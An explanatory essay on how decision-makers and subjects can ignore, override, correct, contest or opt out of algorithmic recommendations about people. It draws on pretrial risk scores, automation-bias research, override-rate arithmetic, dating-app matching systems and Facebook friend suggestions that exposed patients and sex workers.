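# Ignoring, overriding and opting out of AI recommendations about people

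## What it means to stay in charge of a recommendation about a person

The kind of software that recommends books, films and hotels now also recommends people. A dating app presents a stranger to a user as a likely match. A child protection hotline worker takes a call about a family and sees a risk score, which ranks the family by the predicted chance of some future event. A high score suggests sending an investigator. Here, "a recommendation about a person" means the output of an AI system that suggests how one human being should treat another. The decision-maker is the human who receives the recommendation and can act on it, such as the app's user or the hotline worker. The subject is the person it concerns, such as the stranger in the profile or the parents under suspicion.

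A decision-maker is in charge only if she can depart from the recommendation and has some basis for choosing when to do so. The people it is about are in a weaker position, since somebody else makes the decision, but they too have ways to influence it.

### Five forms of control

- Ignoring: the decision-maker leaves the recommendation unused and owes nobody a record or a reason.
- Overriding: the decision-maker decides against the recommendation in a process that expects her to consider it.
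- Correcting the inputs: the decision-maker or the subject changes or deletes the data from which the system draws its recommendation.
- Contesting: the subject challenges the decision, and someone with the power to change it has to answer.
- Opting out: the decision-maker chooses in advance not to receive recommendations, or the subject chooses not to appear in them.

Whether someone ignores or overrides a recommendation depends on the procedure around the act. A dating app user who passes over a suggested profile has ignored it. A hotline worker who sends nobody to a family with a high score has overridden the score, because her agency expects her to take it into account. The Global Privacy Assembly is a worldwide forum of data protection authorities. Its *Resolution on meaningful human oversight of decisions involving AI systems* (2025) asks organisations to tell reviewers whether their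 job is to assess a decision the system has made, to accept, reject or modify a recommendation, or to treat the output as one input among many. Without that information, a reviewer cannot tell whether she may ignore the output.

Overriding a recommendation can be hard to distinguish from correcting its inputs. Riley (2024), in *Overriding (In)justice*, interviewed 74 people who work around American pretrial agencies, whose officers calculate risk scores for defendants and report to the judge on whether to release them before trial. An officer in Virginia who disagrees with the recommendation can record a formal override and must justify it in a short paragraph. State guidelines ask officers to override no more than 15 percent of recommendations. But the score also depends on entries that the officers make themselves, such as whether the defendant has a job, and two officers in one agency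 gave Riley different thresholds for employment (20 and 30 hours of work a week). Another officer described what they do when a defendant is on the border between release and detention: "I will go back and play with it and change it". Unlike fixing a false entry, changing a defensible one to see whether the recommendation changes is closer to an unrecorded override, and Riley classes it as one.

Contesting differs from overriding in who starts it and when. The Global Privacy Assembly distinguishes oversight, which runs through the whole decision, from review, which comes after the decision and lets the affected person give their side. It adds that human involvement is unlikely to mean much if recourse comes only once the person has felt the effects. For example, a family might win its complaint only after an investigator has already visited.

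Opting out can also put a person at a disadvantage. Virginia's score requires an interview in jail, and a defendant who declines the interview gets no score. A public defender told Riley that courts hold a note of non-cooperation against the client. Some pretrial officers also suspected that jail staff, to avoid arranging interviews, reported refusals by defendants who had never been offered one.

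### When the recommended thing is a person

A recommended person, unlike a recommended book, can refuse. Computer scientists call software that takes this into account a reciprocal recommender. *Reciprocal Recommender Systems* (2020) defines it as a combination of two one-way recommenders, one that works out which people would suit user *x* and another that works out whether *x* would suit each of them. A recommendation succeeds only if both people respond positively. *Beyond Personalization* (2019), which treats dating and job matching as the main examples, points to a second difference. A shop can recommend the same book to every customer, but an app that recommends the same popular user to everyone will overwhelm that user.

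Reciprocity gives the subject of a dating suggestion a veto, and everyone on the app is sometimes the decision-maker and sometimes the subject. Many other recommendations about people give the subject no veto. Following a stranger on Twitter, an example from *Reciprocal Recommender Systems*, does not require reciprocity, and neither does investigating a family. The hotline worker's procedure leaves out the family's wishes unless someone includes them, so contesting matters much more in official cases than on a dating app.

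The consequences of a mistake also fall on someone other than the decision-maker. Someone who follows a bad film recommendation loses their own evening, but when a pretrial officer follows a wrong recommendation to detain, the defendant stays in jail. Decision-makers often worry about the consequences for themselves. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which supervises how the EU's own institutions handle personal data, says in *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025) that operators may hold back from overriding a system because it might later turn out to have been right. Riley heard of the same fear leading an officer to disregard the score. The officer recommends against bond for anyone facing a rape charge, whatever the score, so that a later crime cannot "come back on me", and leaves it to the judge to disagree. Both responses protect the decision-maker, but they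 don't necessarily lead to a better decision for the defendant.

The EDPS warns that people are not always aware of automated decisions about them. Awareness alone is not enough, because people often cannot tell why a system reached its result and so can hardly judge whether it discriminated against them (Zuiderveen Borgesius, 2018, *Discrimination, artificial intelligence, and algorithmic decision-making*, a study for the Council of Europe). Someone who does not know that a score exists cannot correct its inputs, contest it or opt out of it, which leaves the decision-maker as the only check.

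One argument for that check is that the decision-maker often knows things about the subject that the data miss. She may have met the person, or heard something in a caller's voice. One of Riley's officers said she overrides release recommendations for homeless daily heroin users because she was afraid that they would die, and the instrument predicts rearrest and failure to appear in court, not death. Other officers hesitated over a defendant with an arson charge because, with no criminal record, they had so little to go on. They would recommend release, but with a supervised plan.

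A human with more information does not necessarily decide better. Riley notes that another officer with the same worry about drug use might recommend release and counselling. The heroin case is also a disagreement about what the score should be for. The officer counts a danger that the designers left out, so even perfect accuracy on the designers' target would not settle the disagreement.

### Automation bias and algorithm aversion

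Automation bias is the tendency to follow a machine's output even when other evidence shows that it is wrong. Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick published the classic experiment on it in 1999, and *Automation*, Skitka's report to NASA, gives the details. Eighty students flew simulated flights, tracking a target with a joystick while watching a map and a set of gauges. Half of them had a computer aid that announced events and recommended responses. The experimenters told this group that the aid could fail and that the instruments were always accurate. Over 100 events, the aid failed to announce six that needed a response and gave a wrong instruction on six others.

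Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of the six silent events, compared with 0.18 for students without it. The aided students also followed an average of 3.92 of the six wrong instructions, even though gauges or a map in front of them showed that the instructions were wrong. On average they rated the aid as less reliable than it was (about 82 percent, against a true 94), so blind faith does not seem to explain these errors. Higher error rates were associated with the belief that the aid had taken over responsibility for the task.

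Retellings of the result tend to omit that the aided students did better overall. They got 88.67 of the 100 events right, against 83.68 for the others. They gained about eleven correct responses on the 88 events where the aid worked and lost about six on the twelve where it failed, so the aid was worth having. But as Skitka observed, the students performed at almost exactly the level of the aid itself, which was right on 88 events. They contributed next to nothing as a check on it, even though they had perfect instruments and could have scored close to 100.

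Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (2000) describes a simulator trial in which virtually all the professional pilots shut down an engine after a false fire message, though they said afterwards that such a message alone was not enough to diagnose a fire. In Skitka's follow-up with 144 students, adding a second crew member made no difference, and neither did putting the word "Verify" beside each instruction. Teaching students about the bias cut the number of wrong instructions they followed from 3.84 to 2.59 out of six, but did not reduce the number of events they missed. The EDPS cites a 2023 study in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms. Their accuracy fell significantly when the AI's suggestion was wrong, regardless of their experience.

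Algorithm aversion is the opposite tendency, in which people reject a machine's advice after seeing it err, even when it errs less than people do. The name comes from Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey's *Algorithm Aversion* (2015), which reports five experiments. In the first, 361 participants played admissions officer and forecast how well real business students had done, as a percentile among their classmates. A statistical model made the same forecasts from the same application data. Some participants first saw how the model performed on 15 students, some made their own forecasts and saw the results, some did both, and a control group did neither. Everyone then chose whether the model's forecasts or their own for ten more students would determine their cash bonus.

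The model's forecasts for those ten students missed by about 22 percentiles on average, and participants' own missed by about 27. Yet people who had seen the model's forecasts were less likely to choose it than people who had not. Confidence in the model was 3.04 on a five-point scale in the control group and 2.49 among those who saw only the model, while seeing their own larger errors barely lowered participants' confidence in themselves. Across the five experiments, 83 percent of those who saw both sets of forecasts saw the model do better, and they still tended to avoid it. The effect also appeared when the alternative to the model was another participant. It was weaker in one experiment on airline passenger numbers, where it was not statistically significant among people who had seen the model do better, but it reappeared in a larger repeat with 1,036 participants.

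Logg, Minson and Moore (2019) complain in *Algorithm appreciation* that others cite this influential paper on the effect of seeing an algorithm err as if it measured how often people use algorithms in general. They claim in their own title that people prefer algorithmic to human judgment. Participants in the admissions experiment also had to use the model for all ten students or for none. Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey returned to the subject in *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* (2020) and reported that people will use an algorithm if they can modify its forecasts, even slightly. People may therefore accept a tool partly because they can override it, though that does not mean their modifications improve anything.

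The two biases contradict each other less than they seem to, because they appeared under different conditions. Skitka's students were busy with a joystick and had an aid that was usually right, while the admissions participants watched a model err repeatedly before making one deliberate choice. A hotline worker could easily show both biases, accepting scores unchecked on a busy shift and distrusting them for months after one notorious error. Neither experiment fully matches her situation, though. The simulator's gauges were always right, so checking them always helped. The admissions participants knew nothing about a student that the model lacked, so deferring to it was always the better choice. Someone deciding about a real family has no perfect gauge and may well know something the model does not.

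### What an override rate can and cannot measure

If people both follow machines too readily and reject them too readily, how often they disagree with the machine may help show whether they are in charge. The EDPS's *Checklist on human intervention on automated decision-making (ADM)* (2026) lists override frequency as a possible performance indicator for oversight, alongside the rate at which reviewers detect errors. A small calculation shows why override frequency is not enough on its own.

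Suppose a tool answers yes or no in 100 cases, such as whether to investigate a family, and gets 15 of them wrong. A reviewer overrides 20 of the answers. Because there are only two possible answers, overriding a wrong one makes it right (a corrective override) and overriding a right one makes it wrong. If 12 of her 20 overrides are corrective, 3 of the tool's errors remain and she adds 8 of her own, for a total of 11, so she has improved on the tool. If she instead picks her 20 cases at random, her override rate is still 20 percent, but only about 15 percent of her overrides, or 3, will be corrective. Then 12 of the tool's errors remain and she adds 17, for a total of 29.

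| Overrides that hit an error, out of 20 | Tool's errors left | New errors added | Total errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| 12 | 3 | 8 | 11 |
| 10 | 5 | 10 | 15 |
| 8 | 7 | 12 | 19 |
| 3 | 12 | 17 | 29 |

In general, if the tool makes *E* errors and the reviewer overrides *k* cases, of which *h* were errors, the number of errors afterwards is (*E* − *h*) + (*k* − *h*), or *E* + *k* − 2*h*. So if both kinds of error do equal harm, overriding helps only when *h* is more than half of *k*. The reviewer in the row with 8 hits finds errors at well over twice the rate of chance, so she clearly has some ability to spot them, but the families would still be better off if she had accepted all the tool's recommendations.

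*On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (2024) reports that critics of human oversight question why an expert's corrections should help when organisations adopt many of these systems because they expect them to outperform human experts. The same formula answers this objection. The expert's corrections help if she is right more often than not in the cases where she steps in. Even a reviewer who would do worse than the tool if deciding all 100 cases on her own can manage that if she chooses well when to step in.

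In decisions about people, it is usually wrong to assume that both kinds of error are equally bad. Suppose missing a child in danger is four times as bad as a needless investigation. Then changing "don't investigate" to "investigate" does more good than harm if more than one in five such overrides corrects an error, while the reverse change does so only if more than four in five do. A single override rate combines both kinds of override. Someone also has to choose this ratio, and the families who are needlessly investigated rarely have a say in it.

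Real override rates also miss some overrides. Virginia's 15 percent guideline covers only formal ones. Riley found officers staying under it by writing mitigating or aggravating remarks to the court instead, and an altered employment entry is never recorded as a disagreement. A low override rate doesn't prove deference either, since officers who check every case carefully and find the tool mostly right will also follow it frequently. Yet the EDPS calls the Harm Assessment Risk Tool, which police in Durham, England, introduced in 2017 to sort suspects by risk of reoffending, a classic case of automation bias because officers frequently followed it. Under the guidelines quoted in AEPD's *Evaluating human intervention in automated decisions*, European regulators don't count a reviewer who routinely applies the output without any real influence on the result, but an agreement rate alone cannot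 identify such a reviewer.

We need to know what share of overrides corrected a wrong recommendation, but often nobody can find out which recommendations were wrong. A defendant in jail, for example, has no chance to show that he would have come back to court. One way around this is to plant cases with known errors and see whether reviewers catch them, which the Global Privacy Assembly suggests under the name "secret shopping". *Just AI Governance and the Forbidden-Boundary Principle* (2026) recommends combining correction rates with a qualitative review of individual cases, since a high rate is not necessarily a good sign. It similarly warns that the people being assessed may file no objection because they don't know the procedure or fear that complaining will count against them.

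## Dating apps: suggested partners, and how users accept, edit or refuse them

Refusing a recommendation is easier on a dating app than in a courthouse or a child protection office, because a user can swipe past a profile. But the app records each swipe and uses it to choose whom to show next, and it filters out some people before the user sees anyone. The user's control therefore also depends on the ranking, which is much harder to influence.

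### How the app ranks a pair

*Reciprocal Recommender Systems* describes how dating software predicts how interested a user would be in a possible partner and how interested that partner would be in the user, each as a number between 0 and 1. The software combines the two numbers into one score for the pair, then shows the user the highest-scoring partners.

Content-based methods infer which profile attributes a user prefers from the people she has liked or messaged, then look for those attributes in new profiles. Collaborative filtering compares the behaviour of different users. If two women have liked many of the same men, a man whom one of them likes will probably appeal to the other. Similarly, if the same men tend to like both women, someone who likes one will probably like the other. Apps also ask users what they want, but in a study that *Reciprocal Recommender Systems* reviews, preferences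 inferred from behaviour were a much better predictor than stated preferences.

Many systems combine their estimates of two people's interest in each other by taking the harmonic mean, which for two numbers *p* and *q* is 2*pq*/(*p* + *q*). A simple average works badly because it can hide one person's lack of interest. Suppose the app puts Anna's interest in Ben at 0.9 and Ben's interest in Anna at 0.1. Their average is 0.5, the same as for Anna and Carl, who are each moderately interested at 0.5, but Ben will almost certainly turn Anna down. The harmonic mean is 0.18 for Anna and Ben and 0.5 for Anna and Carl.

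| Predicted interest, each way | Average | Geometric mean | Harmonic mean | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 and 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| 0.6 and 0.4 | 0.50 | 0.49 | 0.48 | 0.24 |
| 0.8 and 0.2 | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.32 | 0.16 |
| 0.9 and 0.1 | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.18 | 0.09 |

The harmonic mean stays close to the lower of the two predictions, which makes sense when either person can refuse. In the one comparison that *Reciprocal Recommender Systems* cites, it beat both the average and the geometric mean. But another formula, the cross-ratio uninorm, did as well as the harmonic mean or slightly better in some settings. It divides *pq* by *pq* + (1 − *p*)(1 − *q*). Like the average, it gives every pair in the table 0.5, but it pushes two high predictions higher and two low ones lower (0.9 and 0.9 become 0.99).

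*Reciprocal Recommenders* (Pizzato, Rej and colleagues), which defined this class of software, also considers a weighted sum of two users' interest in each other. If a user wants people closely matched to her own taste and doesn't mind a few rejections, the app can give her interest more weight. With weights of 0.8 and 0.2, Anna and Ben score 0.74 and move ahead of Anna and Carl. An app could let the user set that weight with a slider, so that she could decide how many unlikely matches to see. Her choice would also affect Ben, who would get more messages from people he doesn't want to meet.

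Without such a setting, Anna never sees Ben, so she has no suggestion to ignore or override. The app has in effect turned her down on his behalf. If the 0.1 was wrong, nobody is likely to find out, because Ben doesn't get the chance to like her back. There is a good reason to accept this. As Pizzato and colleagues point out, contacts that suit only one of the two people are unlikely to develop further. But although reciprocity gives each person a veto, the app partly exercises it for them by predicting how they would use it.

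### Congestion

Dating apps can make bad recommendations overall even when they score every pair accurately, because the same few people may score highly with thousands of users. Economists call this congestion. In *Integrating Predictive Models into Two-Sided Recommendations*, Sekiya, Otani and colleagues (2026) studied congestion on CoupLink, a Japanese dating service with over 1.5 million cumulative users, where men mostly send the first like and women decide whether to return it.

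For each pair, CoupLink predicts the probability that the man logs in, that he then likes the woman, that she logs in, and that she likes him back. It multiplies these four probabilities to get the chance of a mutual like, which the researchers call a date, although it only lets the two exchange messages. If the probabilities are 0.5, 0.2, 0.5 and 0.1, the chance is 0.005, or one in 200. The standard system showed each man the women with whom he had the highest chance of a mutual like, so women who logged in often and readily returned likes appeared repeatedly and had more admirers than they could talk to.

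To measure the waste, Sekiya and colleagues count "effective dates". They assume that a woman with several dates on one day picks one of them at random to take further. A woman who can expect *μ* dates then contributes 1 − e^(−*μ*) effective ones, which can never exceed one. If the recommendations lead to six expected dates, all with one woman, they count as almost exactly one effective date. If the six are spread evenly across six women, they count as 6 × 0.632, or about 3.8. The total falls short of six because an expectation of one date means none on some days and two or more on others. The researchers say they use random choice as a convenient way to discount for congestion, not as a description of how people behave.

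Their remedy adapts deferred acceptance, a procedure from matching theory. One side makes offers in order of preference, and the other provisionally keeps its best offers and rejects the rest, until no offers remain. On CoupLink, a computer runs the whole procedure using predicted numbers. The researchers cap each woman's expected likes or dates rather than the number of men who see her. A woman who returns nearly every like reaches her cap sooner than one who rarely does.

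CoupLink tried this in Kanto, Japan's most populous region, and the researchers compared the change there with the change in Kansai and Tokai, which kept the old system. Likes rose on both sides within two weeks. Across all women, however, the effect on the chance of a date was close to zero, and messaging declined. When the researchers left out the busiest 0.1 percent of observations (each is one woman on one day), likes, the chance of a date and effective dates all rose significantly. Sekiya and colleagues explain that the busiest women had been attracting huge numbers of likes that seldom led to a conversation. That is plausible, but the system was designed to cut these women's exposure, so the result that includes them deserves at least as much attention.

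Limiting how often an app recommends someone also affects people who never asked for the limit. A popular woman is shown to fewer people, and a man who would have liked her sees somebody else. Pizzato and colleagues mention that an app could instead spread attention by recommending users to others of similar popularity. Neglected users would then stay visible, but mainly to each other. The CoupLink design at least doesn't restrict users in this way.

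Tinder once used an "Elo score", which it now calls outdated and no longer relies on. But the company says it adjusts what users see according to how often other people like or reject their profile. A user's visibility therefore still depends partly on strangers' swipes, and Tinder describes no way for her to look up the result or dispute it.

### What Tinder lets a user change

Besides its usual stack of profiles, Tinder suggests partners through a feature it calls AI-powered matching, or Chemistry. According to Malay Mail's *Looking for love?* (2026), swiping remains at the core of the app, and the feature is meant to get people off the app and meeting in person sooner. The same article cites a Forbes survey in which 78 percent of users reported exhaustion from online dating. *Tinder's Biggest Update in Years Lets AI Curate Dating Matches* (Ticong, 2026) reports that in March the company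 was extending the feature to the United States and Canada, after introducing it in Australia and New Zealand.

To get a recommendation on Tinder, a user taps a diamond icon on the main screen. She answers some questions, which the app asks only once, and decides whether to let it scan the photos on her phone. Then she taps a button to see her "Daily Drop", a profile that the software has picked for her. She can ignore it like any other profile.

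Tinder's camera roll scan is optional. 404 Media's *Tinder Plans to Let AI Scan Your Camera Roll* points out that a camera roll can hold family pictures, sensitive documents and nudes. Tinder's help page *Photo Insights* explains that the scan runs on the phone, but that the app temporarily uploads some photos and shares them with an outside AI provider to find themes such as travel or pets. The company says that it promptly deletes these photos unless the user adds them to her profile, and that it never receives the biometric data the phone uses to recognise her face. In some markets, the phone groups the photos by face so that the user can identify her own. It also groups the faces of her friends, whom nobody has asked for permission.

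A user can skip the photo scan when she signs up, or withdraw the app's access to her photos later in the phone's settings. If she agrees but has too few photos, the app will check back periodically until she has enough, so her consent also covers photos she hasn't taken yet.

The most interesting control is the "Insights Hub", a list of what the software has concluded about the user. She can delete an insight, which stops it influencing her Daily Drops. Few other recommenders of people let users correct inputs in this way. *Reciprocal Recommender Systems* presents a similar idea, that users could benefit from comparing the preferences an app has inferred from their behaviour with the ones they stated. But Tinder describes only deletion, so a user can remove a mistaken insight but has no obvious way to replace it with the right one. It is also unclear how complete the list is, because the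 hub's instructions refer to insights from the questions she answered, while the same help page says that the software also draws on her profile and her activity in the app.

A Tinder user who wants to stop using Daily Drops can leave the diamond icon untapped, though it stays on the screen. Tinder presents this as a free choice, and it is free in that nobody has to look at a Daily Drop. But it is a weak way to opt out, because the user has to make the choice again each time she sees the icon, and not tapping it doesn't delete any of the insights.

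At least some of the insights probably also affect the ordinary stack of profiles, but Tinder hasn't said so plainly. Its help page on AI-powered matching mentions only their influence on Daily Drops, while its page on photos says more broadly that photo insights will help Tinder "better connect you with others". Ticong reported in March that pieces of Chemistry would begin to appear in more parts of the app. In July the company combined recommendation systems that it had previously kept separate, according to DatingNews' *Tinder changed its algorithm to favor profiles likely to lead to conversations* (2026), though the article doesn't specify whether Daily Drops were among them. A user who wants to be sure that the insights don't affect the main stack would have to delete them and refuse the scan, as well as leave the diamond alone.

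Tinder's algorithm orders the main stack of profiles by how active people are, how near they are, the interests on their profiles, and whether their photos resemble ones the user has liked before. Since July its only target has been what the company calls "sparks", conversations that go back and forth at least six times. Earlier systems balanced likes, retention and revenue. Sparks are probably closer than revenue to what most users want. DatingNews reports that they were up 2 percent year on year in August after falling 4 percent in the second quarter. But the company also credits its live events for the improvement, and the new system hadn't reached all users by September. Someone who would rather meet quickly than chat at length might reasonably want a different target. Tinder describes no setting for that, nor any way to turn the ranking off, a kind of choice that European rules require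 the largest online platforms to give their users.

The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), an American digital rights group, argues that dating apps should use personal data for AI features only after a user opts in. The argument is that people share intimate facts on a dating app to meet someone, and a user who fails to find the off switch in the settings hasn't agreed to another use. Tinder's photo scan meets this standard because it stays off until the user accepts it. The ordinary ranking of profiles doesn't, though a dating company would reply that its app has to put them in some order.

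### Swiping as a way of editing

In the main stack, a user corrects the inputs mainly by swiping. Hinge's *How We Connect Daters* explains how this works on Hinge, which, like Tinder, is owned by Match Group. If a user sends too many likes, the software can't identify her preferences, and if she sends too few, it has little data to use. If she skips a profile too quickly, it may treat that as a sign that she isn't interested in that person or in others like them.

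Ignoring a suggestion on a dating app can change later suggestions, which doesn't happen elsewhere. A Hinge user who skips one teacher because she is tired may see fewer teachers the next day, whereas a judge who disregards a risk score doesn't change the next defendant's score. The user doesn't have to explain her skip, so the app has to infer whether she meant "not him", "nobody like him" or "not tonight". This makes skipping an imprecise way to influence its suggestions.

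Hinge also lets users state preferences on matters such as age, distance, religion and ethnicity, and turn some of them into dealbreakers. It shows two people to each other only if each meets all of the other's dealbreakers. A dealbreaker therefore overrides whatever the software has inferred, which swiping can't do. Only subscribers can filter by height, family plans, lifestyle habits and politics. Hinge defends this by saying that everyone's pool would shrink if everyone could apply unlimited dealbreakers. That is a fair reason to limit the number of filters per person, but it doesn't explain why people who pay should have more of them.

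There is little survey evidence so far on whether daters want software to choose partners for them. *AI Companion Apps Are a Dating Deal-Breaker for Many Singles* (Mitchell, 2026) reports on a 2026 Match Group survey of 1,000 single Americans. Most were comfortable with AI help on a bio or with ideas for a date, but a majority saw the use of an AI companion, a chatbot that simulates a romantic partner, as a red flag. Some also distrusted AI-written messages. These findings concern how daters use AI, not how apps choose partners for them, and Match Group sells the kind of help that respondents approved of.

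### What people do with a suggested partner

Users can swipe past a suggestion, but that doesn't show how often they do so or how much recommendations sway them. *Online dating system design and relational decision making* (Tong, Hancock and Slatcher, 2016) reports two experiments on this with single, heterosexual students. In the first, 43 students wrote dating profiles and described what they wanted in a partner. A week later, 19 of them chose a partner from four profiles. The other 24 saw one profile, which the researchers said an algorithm called START had picked as the best match. The researchers had made up the algorithm and all the profiles.

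Students who chose for themselves felt more in control than those given a recommendation (4.45 against 3.37 on a seven-point scale), but they weren't significantly more satisfied or more eager to meet the person. A further analysis suggested that two effects had cancelled out: choosing gave students a sense of control, which was associated with satisfaction, while a recommendation reassured them as a friend's approval might. This explanation is tentative, because the study had only 43 students and found no overall difference to explain. One group also saw four profiles and the other only one, so the design can't separate the effect of choosing from the effect of seeing more profiles.

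The second experiment fixed this. All 83 students saw the same four profiles and picked the person they found most attractive. The experimenters told 35 of them that START had found all four compatible and had marked one as the best match. The best match was always the same profile, which had done no better than the others in an earlier rating. Nineteen of the 35 chose it, compared with about nine expected by chance. The choices of the 48 students who got no recommendation showed no significant pattern.

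The label therefore changed the choice of perhaps ten people out of 35. Yet the students who received it felt more in control than those who chose unaided (4.77 against 4.03). Tong and colleagues take this as evidence that blending choice and advice gives daters the benefits of both. But it could also mean that worthless advice changed people's choices and made them feel more in control. If so, a user's feeling of control is poor evidence that she has it, and companies may learn little by asking users whether they feel in control.

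Sixteen of the 35 students resisted the suggestion, so the experiment doesn't show that people are unable to. Going along with a label also has no downside when four profiles are about equally attractive and no date will follow. Real users have more at stake and may look more closely at the profiles. And because the students had to pick somebody, the study couldn't measure rejection of every profile, the refusal that matters most on an app.

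In a 2014 blog post, OkCupid co-founder Christian Rudder described an experiment on the dating site's users. OkCupid shows users a match percentage, and in the experiment it told pairs whom its algorithm rated at 30 percent that they were a 90 percent match. These users sent more first messages than pairs who saw the true figure, and their messages more often grew into conversations. OkCupid told the users their correct percentages after the experiment.

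This makes it harder to dismiss the student result as an artefact of the laboratory. It also shows that people who are free to ignore a number may have no basis for deciding when to do so. OkCupid's users could disregard the 90 percent figure, but they had no means of telling that it was false. The test can't show whether the extra conversations were a loss to anyone. Some of the pairs may have got on well, in which case the 30 percent figure was the less accurate one for them.

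Belief in the algorithm may also matter after people choose whom to meet. In a study published in 2021, Liesel Sharabi, a communication researcher, surveyed online daters before and after a first date. People with more faith in matching algorithms tended to report better first dates. One explanation is that they expected to like the other person and behaved accordingly. But Sharabi measured people's existing beliefs, so the believers may have been more optimistic in general, or may have had good experiences with the software before. Her survey also included only daters who had already agreed to meet, so it provides almost no evidence about whether people feel able to turn a suggestion down.

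Even so, there is a case for letting software narrow the field. In an experiment that Tong and colleagues summarise, people chose from sets of 30, 60 or 90 profiles. Those with larger sets were less selective and ended up with partners further from their stated ideal. A short list can help a user act on her preferences when a long one tires her. The strength of this argument depends on whether the stated ideal was worth following, and there is some reason to doubt that, given the evidence that behaviour predicts interest better than stated preferences do.

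### Being shown to other people

A dating app recommends each user to other people, and the simplest way for users to control this is to hide their profiles. All About Cookies' *Is It Time to Delete Tinder?* describes a setting, "Show me on Tinder", that hides a profile from potential matches without deleting the account. Users can also block specific people, such as an ex-partner or a colleague, but they need to know whom they want to avoid.

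Hiding a profile protects the user well but makes dating harder, since people who can't see a profile can't like it. Taking a break can also make the app show a user less. Tinder gives priority to people who use the app regularly. CoupLink multiplies four numbers to get a score, and one is the chance of logging in, so if a woman's predicted chance falls by half, her score with every man does too. Declining to answer a question can also reduce exposure. When a Hinge user selects "prefer not to say" about children or drinking, Hinge doesn't show her to anyone who has set a dealbreaker on that point. This keeps the fact private, but she loses the chance to explain herself to those people in person.

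None of these settings helps someone whom the app rarely shows to anyone. Breeze, a Dutch dating app that sends matched users straight to a date, suspected that users with a non-Dutch background or a darker skin colour had a lower chance of a match. It asked the Netherlands Institute for Human Rights, which gives non-binding judgments on discrimination, to assess its algorithm. In 2023 the Institute concluded that Breeze was both allowed and required to adjust the algorithm to prevent discrimination.

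A reciprocal recommender can produce this result without holding any data on ethnicity. If many users pass over people of a certain background, the software predicts less interest in them. Suppose it lowers a woman's predicted interest in one such man from 0.5 to 0.3, while his predicted interest in her stays at 0.5. The harmonic mean of the two scores falls from 0.5 to about 0.38, and he moves down her list even if she has never passed over anyone like him. Fewer people see him, so he gets fewer likes, and the next round of predictions may be lower still. Tinder says that its algorithm doesn't track religion or ethnicity, but likes, rejections and similar-looking photos can carry much of the same information.

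The Breeze judgment leaves a woman free to refuse a man for any reason she likes. It concerns whether the app may withhold him from other women because she refused him, and her right to refuse doesn't extend that far. The withholding therefore can't be defended on the grounds that the app is only predicting users' choices accurately. A more practical worry is that an adjusted algorithm will show some people to users who are likely to reject them, so the people it is meant to help will get more refusals along with more chances. The size of that effect depends on whether the low predictions were right, which an app can only learn by showing the profiles.

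## Friend suggestions and social feeds: being recommended to others, and the choice of an unprofiled feed

People who join a dating app expect it to show them to strangers, and they can hide or pause their profiles when they no longer want that. Many people join a social network just to keep up with people they already know, but the network also recommends them to others. Facebook does this through People You May Know, a list of users someone might want to add as friends. Someone who sees the list can ignore it or dismiss a name. The people on the list usually can't tell who has seen them there, and they have a much harder time getting off it.

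### How People You May Know picks people

*Facebook People You May Know AI system*, a page Meta updated in December 2024, describes three steps in suggesting friends. The software first gathers candidates, such as friends of the user's friends or members of the same groups. It then ranks them by how likely the user is to engage with their profiles. Finally, it filters out profiles that may break Facebook's rules.

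As on a dating app, the software predicts both how likely the user is to send a friend request and how likely the other person is to accept it. The first prediction uses factors such as the share of friends the two have in common and how often people open the other person's profile when they see it suggested. The second uses the number of requests the other person has left pending or turned down.

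Another signal is whether the candidate has uploaded the user's contact details. If Erik lets Facebook read his phone's address book, which contains Dana's number, Facebook can take this as a sign that Dana might want to add him, even if she has never shared any of her own contacts.

Neither prediction estimates whether the candidate wants to be on the list. The prediction of acceptance comes closest, but people can decline a friend request only after the sender has seen their name. Being able to refuse protects people fairly well on a dating app, but with friend suggestions it comes too late for anyone harmed by the suggestion itself.

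Facebook used to disclose less about how it chooses friend suggestions. In 2017 its help page listed mutual friends, shared groups and photo tags, networks such as a school or workplace, and uploaded contacts. A spokesperson told Gizmodo that Facebook used more than 100 signals and that none would trigger a suggestion alone. Meta's current page lists dozens, but only as "some of" the significant ones, and the company says they change frequently. Users also can't learn from a general list which signals produced a particular suggestion.

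### People whom a suggestion exposed

The journalist Kashmir Hill reported several cases in which that gap mattered. Splinter's *Facebook recommended that this psychiatrist's patients friend each other* (2016) describes a psychiatrist whom Hill calls Lisa. Facebook had begun to suggest Lisa's patients to her as friends, and then to one another. One of them, a snowboarder in his thirties, noticed older and infirm people on his list and guessed that they were also Lisa's patients. Lisa recognised some of them but couldn't tell him without breaking confidentiality. Another patient learned the full name of someone she had seen in the office lift. Lisa's patients included people with HIV, people who had attempted suicide, and women in violent relationships.

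Lisa hadn't shared her contacts with Facebook, but she had given it her mobile number. Hill guessed that many patients had that number in their phones. If several of them had uploaded their address books, the software would have found Lisa's number in each and could have inferred that these people were all connected. Facebook couldn't confirm this. Its spokesperson said the company couldn't explain a suggestion without more information from the people involved, and Lisa's duty of confidentiality prevented her from putting Hill in touch with her patients.

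Lisa herself suspected that Facebook had used her location, because she had logged in at the office. She had some reason to, since The Christian Science Monitor's *Facebook admits that it tracks your location to suggest friends* reports that a spokesperson had confirmed the use of location data. However, the company told Hill that it had used location only briefly, in a test at the level of cities. Lisa's medical community started advising patients to stay logged out of social media at medical offices, or even to leave their phones in the car. That would help if location was the cause, but it wouldn't prevent suggestions based on phone numbers. The patients didn't know which input was responsible, so they could only guess at what to correct.

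Hill's later Gizmodo article, *How Facebook Outs Sex Workers*, describes a woman she calls Leila, who kept a separate name, email address and phone number for sex work and had given none of them to Facebook. Some of her regular clients still appeared among her friend suggestions, and she feared that Facebook was showing them her real name in turn. The company said it did not use data from other apps or the phone's location services, and Leila never found out what had linked her to her clients.

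Ela Darling, a pornographic performer, had a private account under her legal name, which Facebook recommended to her fans. Some of them harassed her and tried to track down her family. She deleted that account. To keep Facebook from recommending her professional account to relatives, she searched for their surnames every few weeks and blocked any who had joined. Blocking let her opt out only one person at a time, and only if she found the relative before Facebook made the suggestion.

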